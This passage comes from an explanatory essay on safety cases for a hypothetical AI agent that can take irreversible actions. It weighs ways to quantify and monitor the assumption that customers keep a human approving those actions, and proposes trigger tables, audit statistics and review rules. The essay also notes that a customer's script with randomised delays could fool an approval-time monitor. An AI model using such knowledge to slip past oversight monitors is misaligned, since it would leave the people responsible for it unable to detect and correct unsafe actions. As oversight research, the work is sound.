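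The same evidence can support a stronger claim at a lower level of confidence. In Littlewood's example, the 4,602 successful demands also support a failure probability below 0.0005 with 90% confidence, or below 0.00015 with 50%. The 40 audits give the developer only about 55% confidence that the breach rate is below 2%. Reporting "a breach rate below 2%, supported by 40 clean audits" in a safety case would hide how weak that support is.

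The developer would need 149 clean audits, or nearly four rounds of visits, to be 95% confident that the rate is below 2%. It would need about 1,500 to be as confident that the rate is below 0.2%, the level at which breaches contribute no more risk than compliant use. Both figures assume that the audits are independent. Repeat visits would provide less evidence, because a customer that passed in March will probably pass in April for the same reasons.

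### Methods that gave implausible answers

Researchers have proposed more elaborate ways to calculate confidence in a whole safety argument. Patrick Graydon, by then at NASA, and his colleague Michael Holloway reviewed twelve of them, described in fifteen papers. Five used Bayesian belief networks, which link uncertain statements through conditional probabilities. Six used Dempster–Shafer theory or its relatives, which distinguish a lack of evidence from evidence against a claim. The other used weighted averages.

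Graydon and Holloway (2016), in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, tried to reproduce the published example for each of twelve methods and then alter it until the method gave an implausible answer. They succeeded for nine. They could not test the other three this way, because two had no published worked example that they could reproduce and the third's example was a poor basis for a counterexample.

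Some counterexamples showed that a method could hide missing or contrary evidence. Averaging is the simplest illustration. Suppose the agent's safety claim depends on ten essential things. Nine have a confidence of 0.99, and the tenth, human approval, has a confidence of zero because the developer knows that nobody approves anything. The average is still 0.89, even though the claim no longer has any support. In other counterexamples, the answer changed with how broadly the author defined the hazards, and some exposed faults specific to one method.

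The proposers had also offered little evidence that their methods worked. Most gave a single example with a plausible result. In one experiment, 31 master's students assessed arguments. A method's answers differed from theirs by about as much as a student's first and second assessments of the same argument differed from each other. But the experimenters had used the students' answers to set the method's parameters, and may have used the same answers to test it. In a survey about another method, 13 of 21 safety experts agreed that it would make assessments of evidence more accurate, but they hadn't seen it tested against cases with known answers.

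Graydon and Holloway conclude that these methods need further validation before anyone recommends them as part of the basis for releasing a critical system. Their 2016 review doesn't cover later methods. A counterexample shows only that a method sometimes fails, and the method could still do better on average than unaided judgement. Graydon and Holloway accept this possibility, but say that supporters would need controlled experiments or historical studies to show it.

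The calculation for a single customer does not have the averaging fault. If the developer sets the chance of compliance to zero, the answer rises to 0.05, as it should. The other criticism still applies, because 0.98 and 0.05 could be poor estimates even though the arithmetic is correct.

### Confidence in a frontier AI safety case

Barrett and colleagues found that small doubts add up when they applied Assurance 2.0 to their cyberattack argument. They took a fragment of the argument with seven components and calculated that they would need 99.3% confidence in each component to reach 95% confidence in its conclusion. The result was the same whether they multiplied the seven confidences together or added up the seven doubts (7 × 0.7% is about 5%). They thought such confidence would be very hard to justify, particularly for judgements about the future, and expected a full safety case to be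 harder still.

A compliance assumption would make this worse. If one of the seven components were A2 for a single customer, at 98%, the other six would each need about 99.5%. If it were A2 for all 40 customers, at 45%, the conclusion could not exceed 45% however good the other six were.

Barrett and colleagues caution that their result depends on the structure of the argument, in which the components were independent and all had to be true. Several different arguments for the same claim might do better. They also suggest including a probability in the claim. The developer could replace "the agent is acceptably safe" with "the yearly chance of harm at any customer is below 0.002". With the invented figures, this would remain true as long as a customer's chance of being in breach stayed below about 3.8%. The developer would no longer need every customer to comply, and 78 independent clean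 audits would give it 95% confidence that the breach rate was low enough. The board would then have to decide whether 0.002 is acceptable, a decision it could avoid when the claim said only "acceptably safe".

To obtain the probabilities, Barrett and colleagues tried a version of the Delphi method, in which experts normally give estimates, see each other's reasoning and revise. They had language models play all the experts. They argue that this makes the estimates reproducible and potentially easier to inspect than human judgements. However, a reproducible estimate can still be wrong. A language model has no information about whether the staff at customer 17 read approval requests unless someone supplies it, and a panel of similar models may all make the same mistake.

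Another of their proposals is probably more useful here. They rank possible objections to a safety case so that a developer knows which to investigate first. The ranking depends on how much an objection would reduce confidence in the main claim, whether it would break the logic of the argument, how likely it is to succeed, and how much work it would take to resolve. The objection that customers skip approvals would rank high on the first three. Resolving it completely would take a lot of work, but asking the integrator about its default setting takes one phone call.

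### What a rough number can do

People who favour numbers can reply to Graydon and Holloway that even a rough answer is enough to show which assumption matters most. NCC Group (2024) takes this position in panel slides, saying that such calculations are meant to "explore assessments and tradeoffs, not deliver verdict".

The agent's figures give this reply some support. Suppose the developer can say only that the chance of compliance is between 90% and 99%, and that the chance of harm without approval is between 1% and 10%. The overall chance of harm could then be anywhere from about 0.0002 to 0.01, a fiftyfold range, so a board should not treat 0.0011 as a measurement. But non-compliance accounts for at least half of the risk throughout that range, and for 99% at the top. The developer can reasonably conclude that it should work on A2 before it runs more tests with approval switched on.

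The conclusion is less secure if the third input is also wrong. It would take about 30,000 customer-years without an incident to support a yearly chance of harm of 0.0001 by observation alone, so this figure must also rest largely on judgement. Models also behave worse under pressures that short tests leave out. If the true chance of harm with approval were 0.005, compliant customers would account for about 83% of the risk, and the developer would have been working on the wrong problem. A ranking of assumptions is therefore safe to use only if it stays the same when every input varies over its plausible range.

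A rough number can also mislead people who did not calculate it. A board member who reads "0.0011" in a summary may not learn that somebody guessed two of the inputs and hoped the third was right. The developer can reduce this risk by giving the board the range instead, along with the reason for each input.

The developer can also replace some guesses with evidence sooner than others. It can estimate the chance of harm without human approval by testing the agent in its own laboratory with automatic approvals. To estimate the chance of compliance, it has to find out what happens inside 40 companies, whose practices may change after it has checked.

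## The view that a compliance assumption should be monitored

A developer that can't prove A2 and doesn't trust its own estimate of it could still keep A2 in the safety case and watch for signs that it has failed. People who favour this approach accept an unproven assumption provided that someone checks whether it has failed and must act if it has. The safety case then needs triggers, which are observations or events, fixed in advance, that oblige someone to review it. For A2, a trigger could be a run of approvals that each took less than a second.

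The developer should choose its triggers before release because it will be under pressure afterwards. If it decides what fast approvals mean only after seeing them, it will find it easy to believe that the customer has a very quick approver.

People who hold this view accept that A2 may be false for a while before anybody notices. With the invented figures used earlier, a customer that skips approval for a year has a 5% chance of losing its records. If the developer notices after three months and stops the agent, the chance is about 1.3%. Monitoring reduces the risk from a breach by shortening it, so it doesn't protect a customer whose records the agent deletes on the first night.

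### Signposts in military planning

The approach owes a good deal to RAND, a nonprofit research institute that helped the US Army plan as far as 30 years ahead. The Army's planners had been extrapolating from trends, which worked badly once the Soviet empire began to collapse. Dewar, Builder and colleagues (1993), in *Assumption-Based Planning*, describe a method that starts instead from the assumptions in an existing plan:

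1. Identify the important assumptions, meaning those whose failure would significantly change the plan.
2. Work out which of them could plausibly fail during the period the plan covers.
3. Define signposts, which are events or thresholds that clearly indicate a change in an assumption's vulnerability.
4. Choose shaping actions, which usually try to keep an assumption true.
5. Choose hedging actions, which prepare for its failure.

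Dewar's later book, also called *Assumption-Based Planning*, applies the steps to a dinner for two on a restaurant patio. The plan depends on warm weather, which nobody can guarantee, so a forecast of rain is a signpost. Booking a table is a shaping action. Asking a neighbour on Thursday whether you could borrow a car on Friday, in case yours breaks down, is a hedging action. In the book, a signpost also means that somebody needs to act, whereas the 1993 definition mentions only the change in vulnerability.

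By this method, A2 should have a signpost, because the safety claim depends on it and it could easily fail. The assumption that customers' clocks are right could also fail, but the safety claim depends little on it. The developer's shaping actions might include building an approval screen that is easy to use and hard to skip. Keeping deleted records for 30 days would be a hedging action.

Dewar and colleagues want a signpost to be both genuine and unambiguous. A signpost isn't genuine if somebody can fake it, as a bank robber can fake a threat with an unloaded gun. They expect unambiguous signposts to be harder to find. In one future the Army imagined, the United Nations replaced the United States as the world's policeman. A single UN intervention would not show that this had happened, and the planners could not say how many would. New weapons were easier to find signposts for, because a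 rival has to demonstrate a technology before it can field it.

A one-second approval fails the first test, because the approver may have recognised a temporary folder. Two hundred such approvals in a row at 3 a.m. are much harder to attribute to a person. They could still fail the second test, because a customer could hide its script by making it wait a random ten to forty seconds before each approval. The developer therefore needs more than one signpost for A2, and Dewar and colleagues expect most assumptions to need several. They also advise planners to consider whether another organisation is better placed to do the monitoring. For A2 this would often be the customer, but the customer has a reason not to report what it sees.

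One example comes from the oil company Shell, which was considering a multibillion-dollar platform to extract gas from the North Atlantic. The plan assumed that gas prices would stay where they had been for the previous ten years. The planners saw that prices could collapse if relations with the Soviet Union improved, because European countries might then drop an informal agreement that limited Soviet suppliers to 35% of their markets. So they listed people who might lead a reform, including Mikhail Gorbachev and the economist Abel Aganbegyan. In 1985, Gorbachev made Aganbegyan his chief economic adviser. This appointment was a more useful signpost than the gas price because Shell could see it before prices moved.

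There is little evidence that the method prevents surprises. Dewar accepts that surprises that did not happen are difficult to count, and points instead to hidden assumptions that the method uncovered. For example, in late 2000 his team told a manufacturer that its plans assumed an endless economic boom. The market fell before the company had fully considered what it would do. The 1993 report acknowledges that nothing done in the short term can prove a planning method works, and proposes judging the method by whether the planners themselves find it useful.

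### Leading indicators

Nancy Leveson, who has criticized safety cases, adapted RAND's method for engineers. *A systems approach to risk management through leading safety indicators* (Leveson, 2015) defines a leading indicator as a warning sign that a safety-related assumption is broken or dangerously weak and that someone must act to prevent an accident. Chemical companies had spent decades looking for indicators that would suit the whole industry, such as maintenance backlogs or the number of small leaks, and she thinks they made little progress. She proposes deriving each system's indicators from the assumptions its designers made.

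Leveson believes that most major accidents follow a gradual relaxation of safeguards, as people trade safety against money or time. Some of the causes she lists arise from change, as when operators learn to take shortcuts. In others, people never properly implemented a control that the designers had assumed would exist. A developer can easily miss the second group. A monitor that raises an alarm when a customer's approvals become faster will catch staff who grow careless, but not a customer whose script has approved everything since installation.

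She also separates signposts from "assumption checking". Designers set signposts for changes they can foresee and plan a response to each. In assumption checking, managers ask from time to time whether the assumptions still hold, which can catch changes nobody foresaw. The developer could set a signpost for a new model version. It probably wouldn't think to set one for a customer moving its approvers to a different time zone, but it might learn of the move by asking how approvals work now.

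Leveson disagrees sharply with people who would assign a probability to A2. Boeing had estimated that the 787's lithium-ion batteries would have one failure of a certain kind per 10 million flight hours, but two occurred in the first 52,000. She would ask only whether an assumption could plausibly fail during the system's life. If it could, somebody should consider monitoring it.

"Could it plausibly fail?" is easier to answer honestly than "how likely is it?", but the answer is yes for almost any assumption about 40 companies, including A2 and the one about clocks. Leveson accepts that nobody can check an unlimited number of indicators and that a programme needs some way to choose. One way is to use the rough calculation in the previous section to rank assumptions by the risk they add.

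### Safety cases that expect to change

Safety engineers have since tried to build this kind of monitoring into the safety case. Denney, Pai and Habli (2015), in *Dynamic Safety Cases for Through-Life Safety Assurance*, proposed a "dynamic safety case", which engineers would keep revising while the system is in service. Their paper gives an aviation example and identifies what a formal version of the method would need. *Design-time Specification of DMSC in Support of Run-Time Safety Assessment*, which builds on the idea, describes the purpose as checking at run time whether the assumptions made during design still hold.

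The proposal goes against an older attitude, summarised in the slides *Dynamic Assurance Cases* (Denney, Menzies and Pai, 2023). Traditionally, engineers wrote a safety case to get a system approved and did not expect to update the argument often. If they had to change it after the system entered service, they took this to mean that the argument had been invalid from the start.

Under the older attitude, the script at customer 17 shows that the developer released the agent with a bad safety case. Under the newer one, the case may have been reasonable on the evidence available at release, and finding the script shows that the monitoring works. The newer attitude suits AI better because models and customers change every few months. But a developer could use it as an excuse to rely on an argument it already knows is weak, promising to update it later.

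A developer that monitors A2 has to connect its measurements to the argument. UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products such as self-driving cars, does this with safety performance indicators (SPIs). An SPI combines a measurement with a threshold and is tied to a particular claim in the safety case. An SPI for A2 could be the number of irreversible actions taken without a recorded approval, with a threshold of zero. A single such action would show the developer that its argument relies on a false assumption, even if the action harmed nobody. The number of approvals per week would not work as an SPI, because no value of it would show that the safety case is wrong.

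Denney and Pai (2024), in *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance*, also tie safety measurements to parts of the safety case. They focus on the safety architecture (the arrangement of safeguards in the system) and use its risk model to make the link. An approval step is one such safeguard, so the developer could measure how often it works and use the result in the calculation of harm.

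For AI systems, the closest counterpart is the "continuous-evolution pattern" in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026). Its main claim is that a system remains acceptably safe after a particular update. The support for this claim consists of a formal change procedure, tests showing the new version does not perform significantly worse than the old one, SPIs that stay within bounds declared beforehand, and a record of who approved the revised case. Lee and colleagues note that a company using another firm's model may not control when the model changes. A customer with its own safety case would therefore need the developer to tell it about updates, just as the developer needs the customer to tell it about new tools.

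Lee and colleagues did not try out this pattern in their case study, which examined a government system where GPT-4o replaced one of two human reviewers of bids for contracts. Using 200 synthetic bids, they argued that the new arrangement was no less consistent than the old one. They compared the two at a single point in time, so the study gives no evidence about whether the indicators would detect a later change.

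### Attaching a monitor to the diagram

Core GSN has no place to record a sign of failure or a response. Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases*, would add both as labels that software can read. Applied to A2, their design would work roughly like this:

1. The developer rewrites A2 as a goal, because the framework attaches monitors to goals and not to assumptions.
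2. It labels the goal as having a "runtime assumption monitor" and gives the monitor an identifier that also appears in the logs.
3. It writes the condition for the software to check, such as "every irreversible action has an approval from a signed-in user".
4. If an action breaks the condition, the software marks the goal "Reopened" and attaches the log entry or a record of the response.
5. The developer sorts the affected goals into valid, invalid and uncertain. It then plans new evidence for the last two groups, taking into account how much the evidence would cost and how much the goal matters for safety.

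A "Reopened" mark means that a review is needed, so it is milder than the cross in GSN's dialectic extension, which marks an element as defeated. The framework also has "confidence monitors", which reopen a goal when a score falls below a threshold such as 0.95, and they need a reliable way to calculate that score. Abeywickrama and colleagues mention methods including Bayesian networks and Dempster–Shafer theory, two of the approaches for which Graydon and Holloway found implausible answers.

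The demonstration covered much less than the design. Abeywickrama and colleagues modelled a robot that patrols four points in a nuclear store, measures radiation and stops if the level is too high. They built a tool that redraws part of the GSN argument whenever someone changes the properties to verify. They inserted the monitoring labels by hand and left the monitors for future work, so no running monitor has yet marked a goal "Reopened" in this framework. Compliance in an office is also harder to monitor than radiation, because nothing in the customer's software measures whether an approver is thinking.

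Another tool, *OntoGSN* (Momcilovic, Gallina and colleagues, 2025), makes the argument searchable. It translates Version 3 of the GSN standard into an ontology, a formal vocabulary that lets software draw conclusions and answer questions about a diagram. A developer could use it to find which goals a particular defeater affects, or which lowest-level goals have no evidence. Another query finds evidence added more than 180 days ago. This query would miss A2, which has no evidence, so the developer would need to write a similar one for the age of assumptions. The tool's designers also wanted it to attach a defeater to a goal automatically when a certain kind of file appears.

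Some OntoGSN rules go too far for this purpose. One marks an element as untrue if an assumption in its context is untrue. If the developer had attached A2 to G1, the software would mark the claim that the agent is acceptably safe as untrue because of one script at customer 17. Bloomfield and Rushby call such a claim "unsupported", which would be more accurate. A developer using OntoGSN should change the rule or treat its output as a request for review.

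Momcilovic and colleagues illustrated the tool with an argument that a language model resists adversarial attacks. They checked that the ontology was consistent and could be used to answer 15 questions drawn up for engineers, domain experts and auditors. They did not test whether a team using the tool notices a failed assumption sooner. The software doesn't check whether the sentences in the boxes are true, so somebody still has to record that A2 has failed.

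### Triggers for the invented agent

The table gives ten triggers for the three assumptions. The thresholds and delays are invented, and a real developer would need to set them from its own records.

| Assumption | Observable sign | Threshold | Who can see it | Likely delay | Required response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | The gateway passes a request to an unapproved site | One request | Developer | Minutes to a day | Close the route and recheck G3 for all customers |
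| A1 | The agent uses a network connection that avoids the gateway | One confirmed case | Customer's network staff | Days to months | Stop the agent there until the customer removes the connection |
| A2 | Approvals arrive faster than anyone could read the requests | 20 in a row under one second | Developer, or only the customer if it has zero data retention | About a day | Hold irreversible actions and ask for an explanation within two days |
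| A2 | An approver accepts a dummy request that a careful reader would refuse | One request | Auditor | Months | Suspend irreversible actions and audit customers with the same installer |
| A2 | The customer adds a tool or a new group of users | Any addition | Customer, and the developer if the tool needs the gateway | Until someone reports it | Check that the tests and approvers cover the change before it goes live |
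| A3 | A customer's logs stop arriving | 24 hours without logs | Developer | One day | Restrict the agent to reading until the logs return |
| A3 | A customer negotiates zero data retention | Any new agreement | Developer's sales and legal staff | None if they tell the safety team | Find other evidence for A2 before signing |
| All three | The agent destroys records, or nearly does | One incident at any customer | Customer | Hours to weeks | Suspend the function involved and look for the same fault elsewhere |
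| All three | The developer changes the model | Any new version | Developer | None | Repeat the tests before release |
| All three | Nobody has reviewed the assumption recently | Six months | Its named owner | Up to six months | Confirm it with current evidence or withdraw it |

Most of the A1 and A2 rows are meant to detect breaches. The rows for new tools, new users, new agreements and new models can also detect drift that breaks no rule. Suppose customer 9 connects the agent to its payment system. The contract allows this, and a person approves every payment, so the approval monitor raises no alert. But the developer tested the agent only on files and records, so nobody knows how it behaves with money under a deadline. Only the row for new tools would catch this before an incident, and only if the customer reports the tool or the gateway reveals it.

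The zero-retention row shows a loss of monitoring that can happen without any assumption failing. A3 already makes an exception for zero-retention customers, so it remains true however many there are. But if their number rises from 4 to 20, the developer can no longer see approvals at half of its customers, and most of the monitoring for A2 stops working at those companies.

The calendar review is the only row that needs no sign to trigger it. It is slow, but it gives someone a chance to notice changes that the other rows don't cover. Leveson would call it assumption checking. The review needs a named owner because it is easy to postpone when everyone shares responsibility for it.

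### What random audits would find

For customers that send no logs, the developer may have to rely on audits. Suppose that 2 of the 40 customers are in breach of A2 and that an auditor visits 10 customers, chosen at random, each quarter. The auditor misses both if all 10 visits go to the 38 that comply. The chance of this is

(30/40) × (29/39) ≈ 0.558

because the first customer in breach must be among the 30 that the auditor doesn't visit, and the second among the remaining 29 of the other 39. One quarter's audits therefore have about a 44% chance of finding a breach. If the auditor draws a fresh sample each quarter, the chance of missing both customers four times running is 0.558⁴, or about 0.097. A year of audits would find at least one of them about 90% of the time.

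A year of audits has about a 90% chance of finding at least one of the two customers in breach but only about a 46% chance of finding both, so the developer will often fix one breach and miss the other. The 90% figure also assumes that the breaches persist and that auditors recognise them. A customer that skips approval for a single busy quarter gives the auditor one chance at most. If auditors recognise a breach only half the time, and their mistakes are independent, the chance of finding anything falls to about 24% in a quarter and 66% in a year. The mistakes may not be independent, because an auditor who always visits in office hours may never recognise a script that runs at night.

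If a developer audited 10 customers per quarter without repeats, it would reach all 40 within the year, so thorough audits would find both breaches if they lasted. However, a customer that passed in March would know it wouldn't be audited again before January. A developer could rotate most of the audits and keep a few for surprise return visits.

Random audits can easily miss one careless customer, but they are good at catching a fault that many customers share. If the integrator in the earlier example had left 30 customers on automatic approval, the auditor could miss them all only by choosing exactly the 10 others, and the chance of that is about one in 848 million.

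The delay before detection matters as much as the chance of detection. With a fresh random sample each quarter, a customer waits four rounds on average for an audit. If it starts skipping approvals just after a round, the chance that the agent destroys its records before an auditor arrives is about 5%. If a log monitor caught the same breach within a day, the chance would be about 0.014%. A developer that exempts a customer from logging loses most of this reduction in risk, and could reasonably require more frequent audits in return. These figures don't show how long real organisations take to notice a breach.

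### Review triggers in current rules

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) contains the clearest official version of this view. The Code is voluntary, and developers can use it to show that they meet their duties under the AI Act. Its safety chapter covers the most capable models. Developers that sign it must justify in a model report why the risks are acceptable, and describe the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. The reviewers of Google DeepMind's safety case asked for much the same.

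A signatory must update the report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined the justification. The Code's examples of such grounds include:

- one of the conditions listed in the report has come about
- the model's capabilities have changed, for instance through further training or access to new tools
- people are using the model differently, or have built it into different systems
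- the model, or a similar one, has caused a serious incident or nearly done so.

A developer that deliberately changes a model must finish updating the report before it releases the change. For its most capable models, it must also update the report at least every six months, with some exceptions, such as when the model has not changed.

These triggers cover both breach and drift. Under the Code, the invented developer could list "customers stop approving irreversible actions" as a condition that would make its justification no longer hold. But the duty to update begins only when the developer has reason to believe this has happened, and a developer that collects no logs and sends no auditors will rarely have one. The Code also lets the developer choose the thresholds.

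Article 72 of the AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a post-market monitoring system, based on a written plan. The provider must actively collect and analyse data on how the high-risk system performs throughout its lifetime, to check whether it still meets the Act's requirements. For the recruitment version of the agent, the plan could include approval times and audit results. Deployers may provide the data, but Article 72, like Article 26, gives the developer no general right to a customer's logs. A developer that needs those logs should say so in the contract and the instructions for use.

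Developers' frameworks tend to tie reviews to the developer's own actions, as OpenAI's does with its reviews before each wider release. Such reviews catch a new model version, which is the easiest trigger in the table to detect because the developer always knows about it. They would not catch a customer that replaced its approver with a script a month after release.

### Whether anyone would act

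Critics of monitoring can point to organisations that collected many measurements but learned little from them. According to Leveson, NASA's Space Shuttle programme was collecting 600 metrics a month just before it lost the shuttle Columbia in 2003, but none of them helped to predict the accident or showed that the programme was becoming more dangerous. People tend to measure what their software already records, and the agent's software records approval clicks. If the developer reports that 99.9% of irreversible actions had an approval, a board may take this to mean that people are checking the actions, although someone can click to approve an action without checking it.

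Leveson's remedy is to start from the assumptions and keep only indicators that respond to one of them. This would remove many useless metrics, but it can't supply a good measurement where none exists. For A2, the dummy request comes closest to measuring attention, but it is one of the slowest and most expensive checks in the table. A developer is likely to rely on approval times because they are cheap to collect, so it should at least compare them with dummy request results occasionally. If customers with normal approval times keep accepting dummy requests, approval times aren't a reliable measure of attention.

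Monitoring is also useless if nobody acts on what it finds. Leveson concludes that "detection alone is not enough" in her account of the 1984 accident at Bhopal in India, where a chemical plant released a cloud of poisonous gas. The plant was losing money, and somebody had turned off the refrigeration unit that kept the chemical cool. Staff then raised the threshold of the high-temperature alarm to match, so it could no longer give an early warning. An audit two years before the accident had reported most of the practices that led directly to it, but the company did not make sure the plant corrected them.

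The developer could repeat this mistake without any bad intention. Suppose its customers give 20,000 approvals a day and 1% of the honest ones take less than a second. If every fast approval raised an alarm, the safety team would receive 200 false alarms a day and would soon stop reading them. Raising an alarm only after 20 fast approvals in a row avoids most of these. But if an important customer keeps crossing that threshold, someone in sales will suggest raising it to 50. The developer should therefore treat any change to a threshold as a change to the safety case, which needs a reason and a reviewer. It should also give the power to suspend a customer's agent to someone who does not depend on that customer's revenue.

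The work of responding gives people another reason to ignore alarms. Abeywickrama and colleagues cite research that found engineers maintain safety cases largely by hand, a process that is expensive and prone to error. The same research found that attempts to trace the effects of a change tend to overestimate them, so engineers redo more of the argument than they need to. Momcilovic and colleagues warn that the effort may put developers off, or lead them to keep a neglected safety case that inspires false confidence. If each of the 40 customers adds a tool or a user group twice a year, the developer faces 80 reviews a year, not counting those prompted by incidents or new models.

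Software can reduce the clerical work, but a person still has to decide whether a payment tool makes the old tests irrelevant. The developer can save more work by reopening less of the safety case after each alarm, which is another reason to write a separate assumption for each customer. After finding the script at customer 17, the developer could check whether any other customer used the same installer and leave the rest of the case as it was.

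## How often deployers keep the conditions set for them

The 98% chance that a customer complies with A2 is an invented figure, and nobody seems to have published a measured one for customers of frontier models. A developer who wants a measured rate has to use one from another field. Researchers and regulators have studied compliance with a law on hiring software, good practice in hospitals, licences for open models, and the instructions for a driver-assistance system.

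### Hiring software in New York

New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, covers employers that use certain automated tools to decide whom to hire or promote. Each employer must have an independent auditor test the tool for racial and gender bias every year. The employer must also publish the results and tell applicants about the tool. Most of these employers lease the software from a vendor, so they are deployers. The penalty is $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

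For *Null Compliance* (2024), in October and November 2023, 155 students at Cornell University searched 391 employers' web pages for audits and notices. The students acted as job seekers and spent up to 30 minutes per employer on its website and its LinkedIn and Indeed pages. The researchers checked what the students found and emailed employers to ask about anything they had missed. Of the 391 employers, 18 (5%) had posted an audit and 13 (3%) had posted a notice.

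The researchers could not tell which employers the law covered, so they warn against concluding that the other 95% broke it. A hiring tool is covered only if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule a person's conclusion. The law can therefore cover one employer but not another that uses the same software, and an outsider can't tell which one is covered. An employer with no audit on its website might also use no such tool, be waiting for an auditor, or have posted the audit where nobody could find it. The researchers use the term "null compliance" for cases where missing documents do not show whether an employer broke the law.

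The share of covered employers that had published the required audit could be anywhere from 5%, if the law covered all 391, to 100%, if it covered only the 18 that posted one. The count can't narrow this range. The sample was also unusual, because it consisted largely of employers that hire Cornell graduates and the researchers had added some that they already knew had posted audits, which probably raised the total. A team including Metaxa (2025) later searched for every public audit under the law and had found 116 by early November 2024, but even a larger count doesn't give a compliance rate without knowing how many audits there should be.

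Of the 26 employers that answered the emails, 23 said that the law did not apply to them. Another used automated tools elsewhere but had chosen not to use them for jobs in New York, which is a legitimate way to avoid the condition. Some of the 23 may well have been right, but each had decided for itself whether the law applied.

Some employers seem to have understood their duty and avoided it. Auditors interviewed for a companion study said that clients had paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to publish it. Employers have a reason to withhold a bad result, since it could help someone sue for discrimination. The published results were suspiciously good. American employers commonly treat a selection rate for one group that is less than 80% of the most successful group's as a warning sign. Only nine of the 386 ratios in the published audits fell below that level, yet auditors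 said that many tools on the market do, perhaps most. A developer that asks its customers to volunteer evidence about A2 should expect a similar bias.

### A second look at the same audits

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller reported on how New York City had enforced its AI hiring law over the first two years. The city's consumer and worker protection department had reviewed 32 published audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same audits and found at least 17 potential problems, according to a law firm's summary, DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). City staff had not used their own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. A low number of complaints would not have been good evidence of compliance either, because 75% of the Comptroller's test calls to the city's helpline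 never reached the department.

These figures show how much a count of problems can depend on who does the counting. If all 17 potential problems are real and include the one that the city found, the city's reviewers caught about 6% of them. The figures don't give a breach rate, because some of the 17 may not be real problems and one employer may account for several.

The earlier calculation from 40 clean audits assumed that auditors never miss a breach. Suppose instead that the invented developer's auditor has only a one in 17 chance of recognising a breach at each customer. Even if all 40 customers were in breach, the chance that every audit came back clean would be

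(1 − 1/17)⁴⁰ ≈ 0.09

A developer could therefore have 40 clean audits even if none of its customers complied. To check its auditor's accuracy, the developer could have a second auditor repeat some of the visits without seeing the first auditor's results.

### Hospitals that test their own models

Many US hospitals use predictive models in their electronic patient records, for example to identify patients likely to deteriorate. A model that works well at one hospital may do worse at another, so a careful hospital tests it on its own patients' data. *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* explains that the American Hospital Association's survey asks hospitals what proportion of their predictive models they have evaluated locally for accuracy, for bias, and through monitoring after installation.

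Among hospitals that used machine learning in 2023, 62.6% had evaluated most or all of their models for accuracy, and 45% for bias. *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems* reports that these figures rose to 70.7% and 56.9% in 2024, when 58.1% also monitored models after installation. In the survey's 2025 round, 2,351 hospitals responded, a rate of 55%, and *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* weighted their answers to represent hospitals that did not reply.

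The hospital figures have a clearer denominator than the New York ones, but they are self-reported. The person who fills in the form is the one who knows most about the hospital's health software, and may also be responsible for the testing. A hospital can answer "most or all" even if it has skipped several models, which is a much looser standard than the "every" in A2. The survey also measures what hospitals do, not whether they had agreed to do it, so a hospital that did no testing hadn't necessarily broken any promise.

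Even by this generous measure, about three in ten hospitals had not tested most of their models for accuracy. If only 70.7% of the agent's customers complied with A2, the yearly risk at a typical customer would be about 13 times the risk calculated for 98% compliance.

### Licence terms that get lost

Developers who release a model for download often attach conditions through its licence. Some licences forbid particular uses, such as military applications or generating misinformation. *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use* (2025) found such "responsible AI licences" on 12.1% of models on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models and datasets.

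Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, compared the licences of AI models with those of the applications that use them. They searched GitHub for Python files that named any of 9,112 popular models, and kept only projects whose code showed signs of running a model rather than just mentioning one in a comment. In 35.5% of the 362,424 links between a model and an application, the application's licence conflicted with the model's.

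In almost 85% of these conflicts, the model had a licence written for machine learning, often with restrictions on use, and the application had a "permissive" licence, which lets people do almost anything with it. Only 0.4% of the applications built on models with machine-learning licences had such a licence themselves. Licences also seem to loosen earlier in the chain, when people on Hugging Face adapt one another's models. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) reports that licence changes there tend to be from commercial and restrictive terms towards more open ones.

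The 35.5% rate depends heavily on what counts as a conflict. When Jewitt and colleagues applied other compatibility tables to the model-to-application stage, the rate was 3.2% with the European Commission's table and 1.1% with one from an earlier study. They prefer their own table because the Commission's was not designed for machine-learning licences, which commonly require an application to include the original terms. Without the conflicts this requirement creates between machine-learning and permissive licences, their own rate would fall to about 5%.

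A conflict between labels also doesn't mean that anyone misused a model. A student's bird-identification project, for example, may have dropped a clause against military use without doing anything the clause prohibits. Some applications may only name a model and download it when they run, and lawyers could disagree about whether that is redistribution. A wrong licence tag on the model or the application would also produce a wrong result.

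The study does show that a condition can be lost before it reaches the person who is supposed to keep it. Someone who finds the student's code sees only the permissive licence. The invented developer has a similar problem with the integrator that installed the agent for 30 customers. The developer's contract with each customer requires human approval, but the integrator's engineer may never have seen that requirement.

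### Drivers who were supposed to watch the road

Tesla's Autopilot steers the car and controls its speed, but the driver must supervise it constantly and take over when necessary. This condition is similar to A2, which also requires a person to pay attention while a machine performs most of the task. From August 2021 to April 2024, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, investigated how well this condition worked.

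NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024), which closed the investigation, covers 956 reported crashes. Investigators excluded 489 for reasons such as too little data, another driver being at fault or Autopilot not being in use. In 211 of the remaining 467, the Tesla hit something ahead that an attentive driver would have had time to respond to. Another 145 cars left the road in slippery conditions, and 111 left it after the driver accidentally switched off the automatic steering. Foreseeable misuse by drivers apparently played a role in at least 13 fatal crashes.

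In 109 of the frontal crashes covered by NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024), investigators could work out how long the hazard had been visible. It was visible for at least five seconds in 59 of these crashes, including 19 where it was visible for at least ten. In 82% of the 135 incidents where investigators could reconstruct the driver's response, the driver braked less than a second before the crash or not at all.

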